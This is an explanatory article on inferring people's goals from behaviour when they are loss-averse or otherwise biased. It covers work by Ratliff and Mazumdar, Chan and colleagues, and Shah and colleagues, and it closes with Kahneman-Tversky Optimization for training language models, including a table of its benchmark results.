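To help someone, an assistant or robot may have to infer what they want from what they do. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and most of its methods assume that people choose well, apart from random mistakes.

Suppose someone turns down an even chance of winning 10 or losing some amount, and takes a sure 1 instead. An observer knows that the loss is worth 2, 6 or 10 to this person, but not which. An unbiased person would refuse only if the loss were above 8, so an observer who assumes no bias concludes that it is 10. But a person who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains (λ = 2.25) would refuse any loss above about 3.6, so 6 is just as likely as 10. If the true loss is 6, the observer who ignored the bias has ruled out the right answer and has a worse estimate than before seeing the choice.

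More data may not let an observer tell a person's rewards from their biases. If λ multiplies the reward, a loss of 6 with λ = 2.25 and a loss of 13.5 with no loss aversion lead to the same value estimates and the same choices in every task. The observer has to know either the reward or the bias to find the other. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites a general proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that any behaviour is compatible with any goal if we allow an arbitrary way of planning. For instance, someone who pursues a goal perfectly acts just like someone who has the opposite goal and always makes the worst choice for it.

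Ratliff and Mazumdar address the case in which the rewards are known and the bias must be inferred. They model a person as a Q-learner that applies the smoothed prospect-theory curve to its prediction errors and chooses actions by softmax. Their method starts with a guess at the curve's slopes and exponents, computes the values such a learner would end up with, and calculates how probable the observed choices are under those values. It then adjusts the guess in the direction that makes the choices more probable, and repeats.

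Finding that direction is the difficult step, because the values have no formula and are defined only as the solution of an equation like Bellman's. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that the rate at which each value changes with each parameter solves a similar equation, and that the update for it is a contraction. The computer can therefore find the rates by repeated substitution, as it does the values. The calculation needs the smoothed curve because it uses the slope at the reference point.

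The error in estimating how a person behaves in a given state shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to that state, so quadrupling the visits halves the error. A person who avoids risky situations therefore reveals little about what they would do in them. Ratliff and Mazumdar demonstrate the method on a grid world and on a model of passengers who decide whether to take a ride as its price changes, using data on prices and travel times from a ride-sharing company.

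### When a bias gives the goal away

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked which kinds of irrationality make a person's goals easiest to infer from their behaviour. They simulated irrational people by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time, such as the discounting, the probabilities or the choice of the best action. Each simulated person had one of 64 possible goals in a small random world, and an observer who knew the exact bias tried to infer the goal from up to 30 steps of behaviour.

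With enough data, every type of bias except the prospect-theory bias had at least one strength at which the goal was easier to infer than from a perfectly rational person. The prospect-theory bias used a logarithmic curve for gains and losses and a multiplier on losses.

A driving example shows how a bias can help an observer infer a person's preferences. A driver who plans well merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake, and one who cares less merges. An observer can therefore infer how much a driver cares about speed from the short-sighted driver's choice but not from the careful driver's. In Chan and colleagues' simulation with four possible goals, watching a driver who looked seven steps ahead gave the observer almost no information, while watching one who looked three steps ahead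 removed about half of the uncertainty.

The gamble above suggests why loss aversion did not help in the same way. If the loss is either 2 or 6, an unbiased person accepts in both cases, so their choice doesn't show which loss they face, while a person with λ = 2.25 accepts the first and refuses the second. If the loss is either 6 or 10, the unbiased person accepts only the first, while the loss-averse person refuses both. Loss aversion changes which losses can be told apart from a person's choices, so it makes some goals easier to infer and others harder.

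Chan and colleagues then gave the observer the wrong model. When it treated a biased person as rational apart from random mistakes, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, often worked better than treating the person as rational in this way. This is encouraging for loss aversion, because estimates of λ vary widely. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and each had exactly one bias.

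Even with a correct estimate of λ, the assistant cannot tell from the person's choices alone whether loss aversion is a mistake or part of what the person wants. It should accept the gamble on the person's behalf if it treats loss aversion as a mistake, and refuse if it treats it as a preference.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans and searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the person's behaviour. To get around the impossibility proof, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the person is close to optimal.

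They tested this on simulated people in 14 × 14 grids. Some planned optimally, while others were impatient in various ways, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each type also had a noisy version. None was loss-averse. The score was the reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

Assuming that the person was optimal gave an average of 67%, and assuming random slips gave 80%. Learning the planner gave about 90% when the rewards for some tasks were known and 86% when they were not. Without known rewards, the network first had to learn to imitate an optimal planner. When this step was skipped, the score was about 3%, because nothing then indicated whether the person was seeking rewards or avoiding them.

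The network's approximations substantially lowered its scores. With optimal people, an exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That holds for people without noise, but over all 12 types the exact planner averaged only 72%, because it scored about 9% on two of the noisy types.

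The assumption that people plan the same way in similar tasks is doubtful for loss aversion. Walasek and Stewart shifted the median loss-aversion coefficient λ just by changing the range of amounts in the gambles, so a planner learned from one set of gambles could mispredict choices in another.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Shah and colleagues used data to infer how people value things. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a well-known method for training language models that instead bases this on prospect theory. The method learns from single answers that someone has marked as good or bad. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the main alternative at the time, needs pairs of answers to the same question, with a judgement about which is better.

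KTO assigns each answer an implied reward r, the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. If the model is now twice as likely to give it, r is 0.69. The value that a hypothetical human places on the change is

λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀)) for a good answer

λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r)) for a bad answer

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly it flattens. Training raises the total value by making good answers more probable and bad ones less so. Ethayarajh and colleagues left out probability weighting because people never see the full range of answers a model might give.

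The reference point z₀ is the average implied reward of the answers the current model would give. If the model raises the probability of good answers without learning what sets them apart, z₀ rises too and the model gains nothing. Because computing z₀ exactly would be slow, the method pairs each question with the answer to a different question, averages the implied rewards, and replaces a negative average with zero.

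The method gives little weight to extreme cases because the curve is flat at both ends. With β = 0.1, an answer 30 above the reference point influences training about 18% as much as one at the reference point. This protects the model from mislabelled examples, but it may also reduce the influence of examples that are hard but correctly labelled.

KTO's default settings have no loss aversion. Both multipliers, λ_D and λ_U, are 1 and the value curve is symmetric, so Ethayarajh and colleagues call the default loss-neutral. DPO is closer to loss aversion, although its design wasn't based on prospect theory. Its value function is log σ, and moving 2 below the reference point lowers the value about 2.5 times as much as moving 2 above raises it.

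Unequal multipliers would not quite be loss aversion either, since they depend on whether an answer is labelled good or bad, not on which side of the reference point it falls. A good answer that has become less probable is a loss, but it still gets λ_D, the multiplier for good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect good answers to be above the reference point and bad ones below it by the end of training. They recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion, though they suggest giving bad answers more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

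They tested variations by training the same Mistral-7B derivative and scoring it on school maths problems (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Version | Maths | Programming | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| Bad answers count 1.33 times as much | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| Bad answers count 2 times as much | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
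| Good answers count 1.33 times as much | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| Good answers count 2 times as much | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 30.7 | 49.0 |
| DPO's curve | 42.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 28.8 | 6.1 |
| DPO itself | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 |

The setting closest to human loss aversion, which counted bad answers double, scored 22 points lower on reasoning and 6.5 lower on maths, but 1.3 higher on programming. DPO's lopsided curve also did worse than the symmetric one. The straight line did worst, probably because it never flattens and keeps pushing down the probability of bad answers. In this experiment, then, the reference point and the flattening curve helped, but loss aversion did not. The scores have no error bars, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

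KTO as a whole matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it still did so for one model after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples. Its lead was larger when people judged the answers than when another language model did. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when the preference data are clean and consistent.

These tests evaluate the trained model, not whether people value text in the way the formula assumes. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text. Fitting the curve to people's ratings of answers would test this assumption directly.

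Later papers use KTO because of the kind of data it accepts. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and attributes KTO's robustness when good or bad examples are much more common to its separate treatment of the two. *SLIME* (2026) repeats, as background to its own method, that KTO can match or exceed DPO without paired data. *SLIME* presents λ_D and λ_U as a way to handle datasets with far fewer good examples than bad ones, a use unrelated to human loss aversion.
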